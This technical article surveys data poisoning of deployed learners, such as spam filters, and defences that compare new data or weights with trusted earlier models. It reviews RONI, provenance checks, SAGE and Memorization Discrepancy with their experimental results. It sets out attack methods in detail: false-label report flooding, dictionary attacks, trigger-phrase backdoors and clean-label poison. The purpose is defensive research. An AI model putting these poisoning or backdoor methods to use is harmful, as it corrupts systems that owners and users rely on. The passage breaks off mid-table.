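# Detecting Poisoned Data in Deployed Learners with Trusted Earlier Models and Weight Norms

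## Learners that keep training after release, and how their data is poisoned

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants or alters examples so that the trained model performs badly, either in general or only on the inputs the attacker cares about. If a model trains once on a dataset, the attacker must poison the data before the dataset is frozen. But many models are deployed learners, which keep training on new data while people use them, either continuously or in rounds. Each new batch gives the attacker another chance to poison the model.

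Owners accept the risk of poisoning because the data their models see changes after release. Spammers reword their messages, malware authors rewrite their code, and sensor readings in an industrial plant shift, so a model that stops training becomes less accurate. Change that doesn't come from poisoning is usually called drift. One family of defences tries to let models keep adapting to drift by checking new data, or its effect on the model, against an earlier version that the owners trust.

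Real cases of poisoning are scarce because attackers seldom control any part of training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes three. In all three, the attackers created the poisoned data after the model's release and relied on the model continuing to update. The clearest harm was to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that updated in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. In another case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family.

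The third case is a series of attacks on Gmail's spam filter. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes them first-hand in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would train on the reports. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not report that any worked.

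### How an update happens

For example, a mail provider might run a simplified filter of the same kind on all incoming messages. Users correct its mistakes with two buttons, "report spam" and "not spam". Each press produces a labelled example, which is a message paired with the class the user gave it. At the end of the week, the provider trains the filter on that week's batch of examples.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each example, the training software computes a prediction and a loss, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss and moves each one slightly that way, which is called a gradient step. An update may be a single step or a long retraining round on the week's batch and the older archive together. Either way, it produces a new set of weights.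 A saved copy of the weights at one moment is called a checkpoint.

Developers should test the new checkpoint before releasing it to users. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, part of the documentation for Google's machine-learning library, describes a common method, in which software compares the new model with a previously approved one on the same evaluation data. If the new model meets the developer's criteria relative to the old one (for example, if its score is no lower), the software marks it as "blessed" and it may go into production. A TensorFlow tutorial (2021) gives the outcome as a single yes or no. Bursztein recommends a similar test for abuse filters, in which every new classifier must correctly classify a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content before launch.

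A validated model is a checkpoint that has passed its acceptance tests and that its owners therefore trust. When a candidate fails, the provider can do a rollback, which means discarding the update and returning to an earlier checkpoint. Validation is limited because it measures performance only on the messages that someone thought to include in the test.

### Scores, weights and norms

Many classifiers are neural networks, whose earlier layers turn a message into a list of numbers called its features. The final layer holds one list of weights for each class, called the class weight vector. It computes each class's score by multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

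Suppose there are only two features, one for sales language and one for signs of an existing correspondence, and an advertisement has the features (2, 1). Suppose also that the weight vector is (0.8, −0.6) for spam and (−0.3, 0.4) for legitimate mail. The spam score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = 1.0, and the legitimate score is 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.4 = −0.2. Softmax converts these scores to a 77% probability of spam.

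The norm of a weight vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For spam the norm is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0, and for legitimate mail it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Suppose a spammer now reports this advertisement as "not spam". With the standard loss for classifiers, a gradient step changes each class weight vector by the message's feature vector times the step size times the difference between label and prediction. This difference is the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the other) minus the predicted probability. With a step size of 0.1, the spam vector changes by −0.077 × (2, 1) and the legitimate vector changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The second row of the table shows the result, and the third row shows the result after a second, identical report.

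| False reports | Spam vector | Legitimate vector | Norms | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, −0.60) | (−0.30, 0.40) | 1.00 and 0.50 | 77% |
| 1 | (0.65, −0.68) | (−0.15, 0.48) | 0.94 and 0.50 | 61% |
| 2 | (0.53, −0.74) | (−0.03, 0.54) | 0.91 and 0.54 | 46% |

After two reports the filter would deliver the advertisement, though neither norm has changed by as much as a tenth. A real filter has far more features and a much smaller step, so two reports would barely change it, which is why the spammers in Bursztein's account sent reports in bulk. Like a real filter's final layer, the toy's uses only the features, so any other message with features close to (2, 1) now gets through too.

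### What the poison is for

Vassilev and colleagues use the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that lower a system's overall accuracy, making it useless to the people who depend on it. An attacker might flood the provider with random false reports, or make the filter throw out so much legitimate mail that users switch it off and receive all the spam. Because the damage is broad, it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, and a decent validation test has a fair chance of stopping the update.

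Targeted poisoning aims to change a learner's output on a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. A contractor might want a rival's bid to land in the client's spam folder. The target can also be a whole slice of the data, such as all mail from one industry. Vassilev and colleagues report that the amount of poison needed then grows in proportion to the size of the slice. Overall accuracy hardly changes if the slice is small, and an evaluation set with no bids in it won't reveal the attack.

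A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. BadNets, the first published attack of this type (2017), added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. For the spam filter, the trigger could be an odd phrase in the footer. The attacker gets messages containing the phrase into the training data as legitimate mail, waits for the update, and then adds the phrase to whatever spam they want delivered.

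*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on data and models, treats backdoors as the main form of targeted poisoning, while the official taxonomy separates the two. The separation is useful for a deployed learner because a targeted attack depends on inputs that other people send, whereas a backdoor is triggered by an input that the attacker prepares.

Wang and Luan also put the general problem in mathematical form. Write C for the clean data, P for the poison and θ for the weights. Training picks the weights θ*(P) that minimise the training loss on C and P together. The attacker picks P to minimise a loss of their own, measured on the weights that come out:

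minimise L_attack(θ*(P)) over P, where θ*(P) minimises L_train(θ; C ∪ P).

In this version, the attacker may add only a limited number of points and alter each only slightly, so that the poison stays inconspicuous. The attacker's optimisation problem contains a second one, which is the owner's honest training procedure. A deployed learner does not fit this formula exactly, because an update often takes a limited number of steps from the current weights and stops before reaching the minimum. The result then depends on the starting weights as well as the data.

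### Poison with correct labels

The false "not spam" reports are poisoned examples with wrong labels, often called dirty-label poison. A careful human reviewer could catch them one at a time, but review helps much less when every poisoned example has the right label.

A 2008 experiment shows how correctly labelled data can poison a learner. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter, assuming that an organisation retrains it periodically, for example weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack email was correctly labelled as spam. Each email contained a very long list of ordinary words, in one version a whole English dictionary of 98,568 entries.

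SpamBayes gives each word a spam score. Before smoothing, the score is the share of spam messages containing the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages containing it. Suppose a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0, the strongest possible evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker adds 100 emails containing the word and they are labeled as spam, the word appears in 1.96% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, and its score rises to 0.66. The filter now treats the word as evidence of spam, and the same attack can change the scores of thousands of other words at once.

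On a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 such emails were enough that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on. As Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, the 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as the entire original dataset, so a provider who capped the length of training messages would have weakened the attack.

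In a narrower attack from the same paper, the attacker tries to block one particular legitimate email by sending spam full of the words it is likely to contain. When the attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages and guessed only 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. That percentage is rough because the experiment used just 20 target emails.

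The corresponding attacks on neural networks often exploit the features. The attacker alters an example slightly, so that it still looks like its true class to a person but has features close to the target's. Training on the altered example with its correct label then moves the model's prediction for the target toward that label too because, as in the worked example, the final layer produces nearly the same output for both. Clean-label poisoning is the general term for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels. This restriction is realistic because anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process will label it.

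Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but they are harder to filter out. Wang and Luan judge most training-time defences largely ineffective against them.

### Two places to interfere

An attacker can influence a deployed learner through the data used to update it or through the inputs the trained model receives. Poisoning uses the update data to change the model's weights, and the change lasts until later training or a rollback removes it.

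An input sent at query time changes no weights by itself. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments in an email, and who therefore put an invisible one first, containing the names of reputable domains. The filter processed those names, while the user saw only the spam. In an evasion attack like this, the model may not be poisoned at all, so comparing its current and earlier weights would not reveal the attack.

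A backdoor attack needs both poisoned training data and a later live input that contains the trigger. Until that input arrives, the model can appear to work normally, because its validation data almost certainly lacks the trigger. A defender therefore has to detect the poison, either as it enters or by its effect on the weights, and also detect the triggered message when it arrives. A method that does one of these well may be useless for the other.

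In a deployed learner, the same input can also be both a query and a training example. If the provider retrains on all incoming mail, as Nelson and colleagues considered, an email that the filter classifies on Monday becomes training data by the weekend. A spammer who sends a message with the trigger phrase therefore uses the backdoor and may also reinforce it.

### What the attacker knows and controls

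*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, scores each system against one type of attacker at a time, because employees, customers and outsiders have different access. In the spam filter example, an ordinary account holder can write messages that may enter training, label them, and send test emails to their own inbox to see how the filter classifies them, but cannot read the weights or edit the training code. An employee might be able to do both, and statistical tests cannot fix a defence that stores its trusted checkpoint where that employee can overwrite it.

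The share of the batch an attacker controls matters as much as the kind of access they have. To guard against skewed training data, Bursztein first advises preventing any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of it, for instance by capping the number of examples per user or giving repeated reports less and less weight. The cap makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because attackers can buy accounts on the black market.

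Security researchers also classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the model returns when queried. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the data. Attackers with limited knowledge can still train a substitute model, design the poison against it, and rely on the poison also working on the real model.

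Nelson and colleagues analyzed how an attacker's knowledge affects attacks on SpamBayes. They represented that knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. An attacker who knows nothing about the email does best to include every possible word, which leads to the dictionary attack, while one who knows the email exactly needs only the words in it. In their model, extra words never weaken the attack, so knowledge lets the attacker make it smaller and easier to hide, but not stronger.

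An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the model. An adaptive attacker knows which check the owner runs and designs the poison to pass it. Vassilev and colleagues classify such attacks as white-box. In discussing evasion, they describe a history of published defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

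## The reference check and the four premises behind it

A reference check compares new training data, or a model trained on that data, with something the owner already trusts. It turns the comparison into a number, the score, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Take a training example with input x and label y, and write R for the reference, which may be the last validated model, a statistic of its weights or a set of trusted examples. The check flags the example if

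s(x, y; R) > t,

where s is the score and t is the threshold. For a whole batch B, the score becomes s(B; R).

One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the validated model gives to the example's label. The toy spam filter gave an advertisement a 77% probability of spam, so a report that the advertisement is "not spam" scores 0.77. The check flags this report if t is 0.7 but lets it into training if t is 0.9.

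Owners rarely have samples of the poison they will face, so they usually have to set the threshold from clean data. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes some trusted data, uses a generative network to produce more like it, and trains a reference model on the result. It then scores this clean data and sets the threshold 1.96 standard deviations below the average, because low scores are suspicious in this method. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average was −0.57 and the standard deviation 0.21, which gives a threshold of −0.99. If clean scores follow a bell curve, about one clean image in 40 falls below the threshold, or 25,000 in a million. Setting the threshold this way fixes the rate of false alarms, but the owner still doesn't know how much poison will get through.

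The owner must also decide how to respond to a flag. Discarding a single message does little harm if the flag was wrong. Giving the message less weight in training does even less harm, but an attacker can compensate by sending more messages. Having a person review it helps mainly when the label is false. A rollback also discards everything the model learned from that week's honest data.

### What to compare, and how much at once

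A check can compare data, outputs or weights. Comparing data lets the owner act before training, but the owner has to guess how the data would affect the model. To compare outputs, the owner runs the earlier and current models on the same inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are used. Comparing weights needs no inputs, but the size of a change in weights may not match how much the model's behaviour changes.

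The age of the reference matters too. Without an attack, yesterday's checkpoint differs little from today's model, so even a modest change stands out. But if an attack began last week, yesterday's checkpoint already contains some of the poison. A checkpoint from last year probably doesn't, but it also differs from the current model by a year of legitimate drift.

The last choice is whether to judge examples singly or in groups. A single message among 10,000 changes a model so little that the noise of training can hide its effect. Poisoned messages judged together have a larger effect, but if the group also contains honest messages, the owner has to discard or keep the whole group.

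### The four premises

All these versions rest on roughly the same argument, which has four premises:

1. The reference is clean.
2. Harmful data must move the model away from the reference.
3. The measured quantity registers that movement.
4. Honest data moves the model less than harmful data does.

If the reference isn't clean, the check measures distance from a poisoned model. More of the same poison then looks normal, and clean data that would repair the damage may look suspicious. Even a little contamination may be enough to cause this. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cleaning training data, cites tests by Zeng and colleagues of five defences that rely on a trusted set of clean examples. Poisoning less than 1% of the set was enough to make all five fail, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than random guessing. Those references were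 datasets, so the result may not carry over to checkpoints. But checkpoints are trusted because they pass ordinary tests, which a model with a backdoor can also pass.

The second premise can be false, although it sounds almost like a definition of harm. Suppose a new spam campaign starts and honest reports would teach the filter to block it. An attacker can cancel the effect of those reports by flooding the provider with opposing ones. The filter then gets worse at its job because it hasn't adapted to the new spam, but a check that measures only how far it has moved from the validated model would find nothing wrong.

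If the third premise fails, the model has changed but the score hasn't. This happens when the owner measures accuracy on messages that the attack doesn't affect, or the length of a weight vector when only its direction has changed. The owner may then release the poisoned model with more confidence than if they had run no check.

If the fourth premise is false, no threshold works well, because a low one blocks legitimate changes and a high one lets poison through. A product launch or a new kind of legitimate mail can change a filter a lot in a week, and false alarms from such changes may be the main drawback of running a check.

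None of the premises has to hold perfectly. A check that stops half the poison may still make an attack impractical, and one with frequent false alarms may be tolerable if a flag only delays training by a day. But a high detection rate in one experiment supports the premises only for the attack, data and reference used in that experiment.

### Training with and without one message

The earliest well-known check of this type is Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI, which Nelson and colleagues proposed in the same 2008 paper as their attacks on SpamBayes. It measures what a message does to the filter by training with and without it:

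1. Draw 20 messages at random from the filter's initial pool of training mail, and another 50 for validation.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more of the 50 validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five independent draws and average the results.
5. Discard the candidate if the average damage is too large.

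Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack email lowered the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message lowered it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures catches all of the attack emails and none of the ordinary spam.

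The gap is impressive, since a 50-message validation set that is half spam has only about 25 legitimate messages to lose. But the small training set helps produce the gap. One email among 21 is nearly 5% of the data, so it has a far larger effect than it would in a real inbox. Honest spam also has a large effect for this reason, and losing 4.4 of 25 legitimate messages would be alarming in a deployed filter. Nelson and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They tested only spam as honest candidates, so the result doesn't show how often RONI would reject unusual legitimate mail.

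RONI couldn't tell ordinary spam from the messages in a focused attack, which contain the words of one particular email that the attacker wants blocked. The attack changed the filter's scores for those words, but the target email hadn't arrived yet, and the validation messages mostly didn't contain them. To detect the damage, the owner would need a trusted message resembling the target, which means guessing which email the attacker wants to block.

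### Judging data by its source

RONI must train at least one extra model for every candidate message, and the effect of a single message is hard to measure. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed judging data in groups that share an origin, such as a sensor, a user account or a firmware version. They assume that an attacker can compromise some sources but not all, and that nobody can forge the record of where data came from.

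The owner trains one model on all the untrusted data and another with one group left out. If the second model does better on trusted data, the owner discards the group and moves on to the next. The number of extra models depends on the number of sources, which is usually much smaller than the number of examples.

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for owners who have no trusted data. They split every group in half, train on one half and evaluate on the other. This is risky because a poisoned source also supplies part of the test data. They illustrate the risk with a simulation that has one feature, x, and two classes whose true boundary is at x = 0. It contains 200 honest points, 10 poisoned points at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1. All the poisoned points are labelled as the class below the boundary.

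Removing the poison from the training data moved the learned boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the truth. Yet measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation half still contained falsely labelled points at x = 1 and the better model was marked wrong for classifying them correctly. The check would therefore have kept the poison. When Baracaldo and colleagues also removed the suspect source's points from the evaluation half, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and the source stood out. The points at x = 1 look ordinary, since the honest points have a standard deviation of about 3.2.

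The larger experiments used trusted data. In one, twelve simulated devices supplied 1,000 training points, including 200 poisoned points from two compromised devices. The provenance check needed about 120 trusted points to do better than no defence. With 280, the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained only on clean data. The check also did much better than a calibrated version of RONI, which compares an example's effect with the effects of known good examples.

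The provenance check sometimes lowered accuracy. When each device supplied 50 points and the attacker controlled 10% of the devices, accuracy was 85.8% with no defence, 83.4% with the provenance check and 89.0% with calibrated RONI. One likely reason is that the published rule discards a group if leaving it out improves accuracy at all, so one or two trusted examples can cause an honest device's data to be discarded. At 20% compromised devices, the provenance check was again the most accurate at 72.8%, compared with 62.1% for no defence and 65.9% for calibrated RONI.

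These tests were also easier than a real deployment in one respect, because each compromised device sent only poison and each honest device sent none. An attacker who mixed poison with good data from the same account would reduce the group's net effect and might make it positive. Baracaldo and colleagues leave collusion between sources to future work.

### Rejecting examples as they arrive

Both methods retrain models to evaluate data, which is slow for a learner that updates all the time. In 2019, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, replaced retraining with a single prediction. When an example (x, y) arrives at step n, the learner rejects it if

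f_y(x; w_{n−1}) < β,

where w_{n−1} is the set of weights after the previous step, f_y is the probability those weights give to the label y, and β is the threshold. A rejected example leaves the weights as they were. This is the simple probability score from the toy filter, with the learner's own previous state as the reference.

The rule uses the probability for the example's own class because a measure of overall performance can miss an attack on one class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and an attack raises the error rate on one of them by 13 percentage points. The overall error rate rises by only 1.3 points, which the owner might mistake for normal variation. Checking each class separately would reveal the full 13-point increase.

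Collinge and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an attack meant to make a classifier confuse 6 and 9. Poison made up about a tenth of the data during the attack. Without a defence, the error between those two digits rose from 12% to as much as 25%, while the overall error rate changed much less. With β = 0.1, the rule completely removed the attack's effect and didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

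They used the same β throughout. A separate value for each class may work better in practice, because the model is usually less certain about some classes and a common threshold would reject more honest examples from them. Handwritten digits don't drift, so the experiment didn't test the main difficulty in choosing β. As Collinge and colleagues note, a low β lets in more poison and a high one makes the learner slower to adapt to honest change.

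The reference is also only one step old, and nobody has validated it. Any poison that gets past the rule becomes part of the state used to check the next example. Collinge and colleagues assume that the learner has reached a fairly stable state. They expect the rule to push attackers toward subtler and more persistent poison.

Their paper includes a second defence that relies on a slower model and rejects no data. Two classifiers learn from the same stream, one with a step size a thousand times larger than the other's. The system mixes their outputs and adjusts the mixture according to performance on 200 clean validation examples. During an attack, the faster classifier's share fell from 92% to 8%, and returned to 92% after that classifier recovered. The slower classifier limits the damage from a sudden attack, but on its own it would also be slow to adapt to a real change in the data.

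### How the check differs from outlier removal and drift detection

Outlier removal discards examples that are far from the rest of the data, and it needs no trusted reference. A reference check can instead evaluate an example by how it would change the model, and the two methods can give different results for the same example.

The toy spam filter shows how. Its two features measure sales language and signs of an existing correspondence. Suppose the average message has features (1, 1), and the owner keeps one trusted advertisement with features (2, 1.5), which the filter gives a 67% probability of being spam. Two reports arrive. One correctly labels a huge sales catalogue with features (10, 0) as spam. The other is the earlier false report, which labels an advertisement with features (2, 1) as "not spam". The table shows the result of training the filter on each report alone, again with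 a step size of 0.1.

| Reported message | Label | Distance from average mail | Probability of that label before training | Trusted advertisement's spam probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | spam (true) | 9.1 | 99.998% | 67% |
| Advertisement | not spam (false) | 1.0 | 23% | 46% |

An outlier detector would discard the catalogue and keep the false report, which comes from an ordinary-looking message. The catalogue changes almost nothing, because the filter already predicts its label almost perfectly, but the false report makes the filter misclassify the trusted advertisement. Training the filter with and without each report and comparing the results on that advertisement would flag only the false report.

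The rule from Collinge and colleagues with β = 0.1 would accept both reports, since 23% is above the threshold. With β = 0.3, it would reject the false report, but it would also reject a truthful one from a customer who had asked for that advertisement and wanted the filter corrected, because the score is the same whether or not the user is honest.

Distance still matters when the label is wrong. If someone reported the catalogue as "not spam", one step would take the spam vector's weight for sales language from 0.8 to −0.2. Outlier removal and the probability rule would both stop that attack. Outlier removal is worth using alongside a reference check, as long as the owner doesn't expect it to catch poison that looks normal.

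Drift detection is closer to a reference check because it also compares the present with the past. A drift detector raises an alarm when incoming data or the model's error rate has changed. The two methods might even use the same statistic, and neither alarm identifies the cause of the change on its own, but they usually lead to opposite actions. After a drift alarm, the owner often retrains on the newest data to catch up. If the change came from poison, retraining does what the attacker wants. A reference check instead holds the data back until the owner knows more, which is a mistake if the change was legitimate.

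### A reference made of verified examples

Another group of methods uses a reference made of individual examples that someone has inspected. In SAGE, a recent method from Han and colleagues, the standard reference for CIFAR-10 has just 22 images: two verified clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two that an expert has confirmed as poison.

SAGE first trains a network on a separate image collection so that images of the same class get similar features. It then scores each training image x by comparing its features with those of the verified images:

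g(x) = Σ_j e^{τ·sim(x, j)} g_j / Σ_j e^{τ·sim(x, j)}.

Here j runs over the verified images, g_j is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, sim is the cosine similarity between the two feature vectors, and τ is a learned number that controls how strongly the closest matches count. The score is the weighted share of poison among the verified images, and SAGE discards x if the score is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, each of the two poisons must have, on average, at least ten times the average weight of a clean image.

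Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three attacks that use correctly labelled poisoned images to change how a model classifies a single image. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 while discarding fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. EPIC, an outlier-based method they also tested, discarded between 9,000 and just over 20,000 images. SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

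SAGE needs the verified poison to resemble the poison still hidden in the data. It doesn't need harmful data to change the model measurably, because it never compares the deployed learner with an earlier version. An owner facing a new attack may have no verified poison yet. A reference check might help in that case, if an expert inspects what it flags and confirms a few examples. An attacker could also make the poisoned examples more varied, though this would weaken them somewhat. Han and colleagues describe this possibility but didn't test it.

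The reference still has to be correct, and inspection is hard. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered features and correct labels. In the backdoor experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the images in one class. If annotators with that miss rate picked two apparently clean images from the class, the chance that at least one was poisoned would be about one in six. Careful forensic work should do better, but Han and colleagues did not measure how SAGE performs when a poisoned image ends up among the clean ones.

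## Comparing an earlier model's output with the current model's

Verified examples are expensive to collect, but most owners of a deployed learner already keep old copies of the model. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, proposed a score that needs only one such copy. The owner runs a new training example through the current model and through the saved earlier one, then measures how far apart the two outputs are. They call the result Memorization Discrepancy:

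MD(x) = D(f(x; θ_{t−k}), f(x; θ_t)).

Here θ_t is the current set of weights and θ_{t−k} is the set from k epochs earlier. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and k is called the lag. f(x; θ) is the list of class probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to x, and D measures the difference between two such lists.

For D, Zhu and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q, it is

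KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

It equals 0 when the lists are identical. It has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as q gives less and less probability to a class that has a high probability in p.

Suppose a mail filter has three classes: spam, newsletter and personal mail. The table shows its outputs for two messages.

| Message | Earlier model | Current model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
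| Ordinary | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.03 |
| Poisoned | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | 0.70 |

For the poisoned message the sum is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.877 + 0 − 0.179 = 0.70. Swapping the two models gives 0.82, because KL divergence depends on the order. The paper's definition puts the earlier model first, but the published algorithm puts the current one first, so anyone who reuses a threshold should check which order it was set for.

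The formula for Memorization Discrepancy doesn't include the label, so an ordinary advertisement gets the same score whatever the user reports. The rule from Collinge and colleagues uses the probability of the label that came with the example, so it can catch a false "not spam" report on that advertisement. Memorization Discrepancy is meant for attacks that alter an image slightly and leave its label correct.

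### Why altered images should score higher

The attacker makes this kind of poison by using the current model's gradients to find small pixel changes that will push training in a harmful direction. An older model has different weights, so the same pixel changes should change its output less. When Zhu and colleagues measured this, the alterations did change the current model's output more, and the two models disagreed more about altered images than about clean ones.

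They also state a theorem, according to which poison scores higher than clean data by an amount proportional to

L(S; θ_{t−k}) − L(S; θ_t),

where L(S; θ) is the loss on a clean dataset S. In other words, poison stands out to the extent that the model has improved since the checkpoint.

The theorem's proof is loose. It assumes from the start that the effect of poison is related to the loss in this way. It also compares two different alterations of an image, one fitted to each model, whereas the score comes from running a single altered image through both. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the relationship held roughly from epoch 5 to epoch 40 and broke down in the first few epochs.

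If the theorem holds more widely, comparing outputs would work poorly for mature systems. A spam filter may have stopped improving after years of use, so last month's version and this month's would have almost the same loss on clean mail. The theorem would then predict almost no extra score for poison, even at a long lag. The experiments don't test this, because their checkpoints come from the first 40 epochs of training, when the model was still learning the task.

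The explanation also suggests that poison should do less harm if the attacker fits it to the wrong version of the model. Zhu and colleagues tested this with their defence in place. Final accuracy was 78.2% when the attacker used the version from epoch 30, 78.9% for epoch 20 and 79.7% for epoch 10, compared with 77.3% for the current model. They don't give undefended results for these attacks, so the defence may have contributed little to these accuracies.

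### Correcting suspicious images

An owner could simply discard every example with a high score. Zhu and colleagues instead try to repair it, in a method called Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction. For each incoming image, the software:

1. computes the score against a fixed earlier model;
2. if the score is above a threshold P, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the current model's loss on the given label;
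3. repeats until the score is no longer above P or the software reaches a set number of steps, keeping the total change to the image small;
4. trains on the resulting image.

This roughly reverses what the attacker did. If the flag was wrong, the owner loses less than by throwing the image away.

The threshold has to rise over time. The reference stays fixed while the current model keeps learning, so clean images gradually score higher too. Zhu and colleagues use a straight line,

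P = μ + τm,

where m is the number of the batch, μ is the starting value and τ is the increase per batch. The owner estimates μ and τ from clean data. For CIFAR-10 they are 0.5 and 0.02, so the threshold is 0.52 for the first batch and 0.70 for the tenth. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, needs 1.7 and 0.1.

A straight line may not follow the clean scores closely. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average score of clean data rose from 0.29 to 0.78 over eleven batches, by which point the formula gives a threshold of only 0.72. In a run with no poison, 28% of the CIFAR-10 images and 24% of the CIFAR-100 images met the condition for correction. An owner who discarded flagged images would lose about a quarter of the clean data.

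In a comparison of three thresholds, the highest kept accuracy at 87.1% but let 87.5% of the poisoned examples through. The middle threshold let 37.5% through, and the lowest let 12.5% through but reduced accuracy to 80.8%. The three shares let through are all multiples of one eighth, so the test may have used very few poisoned examples.

### How much the method gains

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Each model trained on clean data for 40 epochs and then received poisoned images in batches of 100. The attacker used the earlier batches to prepare the model for a final batch meant to cause a sudden drop in accuracy.

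Zhu and colleagues compared their method with two others. Gradient clipping limits the size of each training step and needs no reference. Adversarial training applies the same kind of pixel correction to every image, whether or not it looks suspicious. The table gives the final accuracy of each run in per cent.

| Dataset (accuracy before the stream) | Stream | No defence | Gradient clipping | Correct every image | Correct by discrepancy |
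|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (86.3) | poisoned | 50.4 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (86.3) | clean | 84.4 | 86.2 | 77.2 | 84.7 |
| SVHN (94.6) | poisoned | 70.4 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| SVHN (94.6) | clean | 93.4 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (59.0) | poisoned | 32.6 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (59.0) | clean | 55.8 | 60.2 | 49.5 | 55.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the method raises final accuracy by nearly 27 points over no defence, but clipping alone provides almost 25 of them. The gain over clipping is 2.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 gain is only slightly larger than the method's standard deviation between runs (1.4 points). The SVHN comparison slightly understates the method's benefit, because the attacker needed nine poisoned batches before the final one, compared with seven with clipping alone.

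Clipping is also better on clean CIFAR data, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100. It is much faster too, taking 0.025 seconds for a CIFAR-10 batch, compared with 0.32 seconds for correction by discrepancy. An owner who expects few attacks would probably be better off with clipping.

In a small test of federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server, Zhu and colleagues used the discrepancy between the earlier and current models' outputs to clip selectively. After 500 poisoned steps, accuracy was 79.8% with selective clipping, 79.0% with ordinary clipping and 69.2% with no defence.

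In the table, correcting every image lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 7.2 points relative to no defence, while selective correction did not lower it. So the score helps the software leave clean data alone, even though it still flags a lot of it.

### A recent reference or an old one

The owner has to choose which earlier model to use, and this choice can determine whether the check works. Zhu and colleagues measured the average scores of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images at nine lags for three kinds of network. The table shows five of the lags, with the clean average first in each cell and the poison average second.

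| Lag in epochs | ResNet | VGG-11 | SmallCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.43 / 1.04 |
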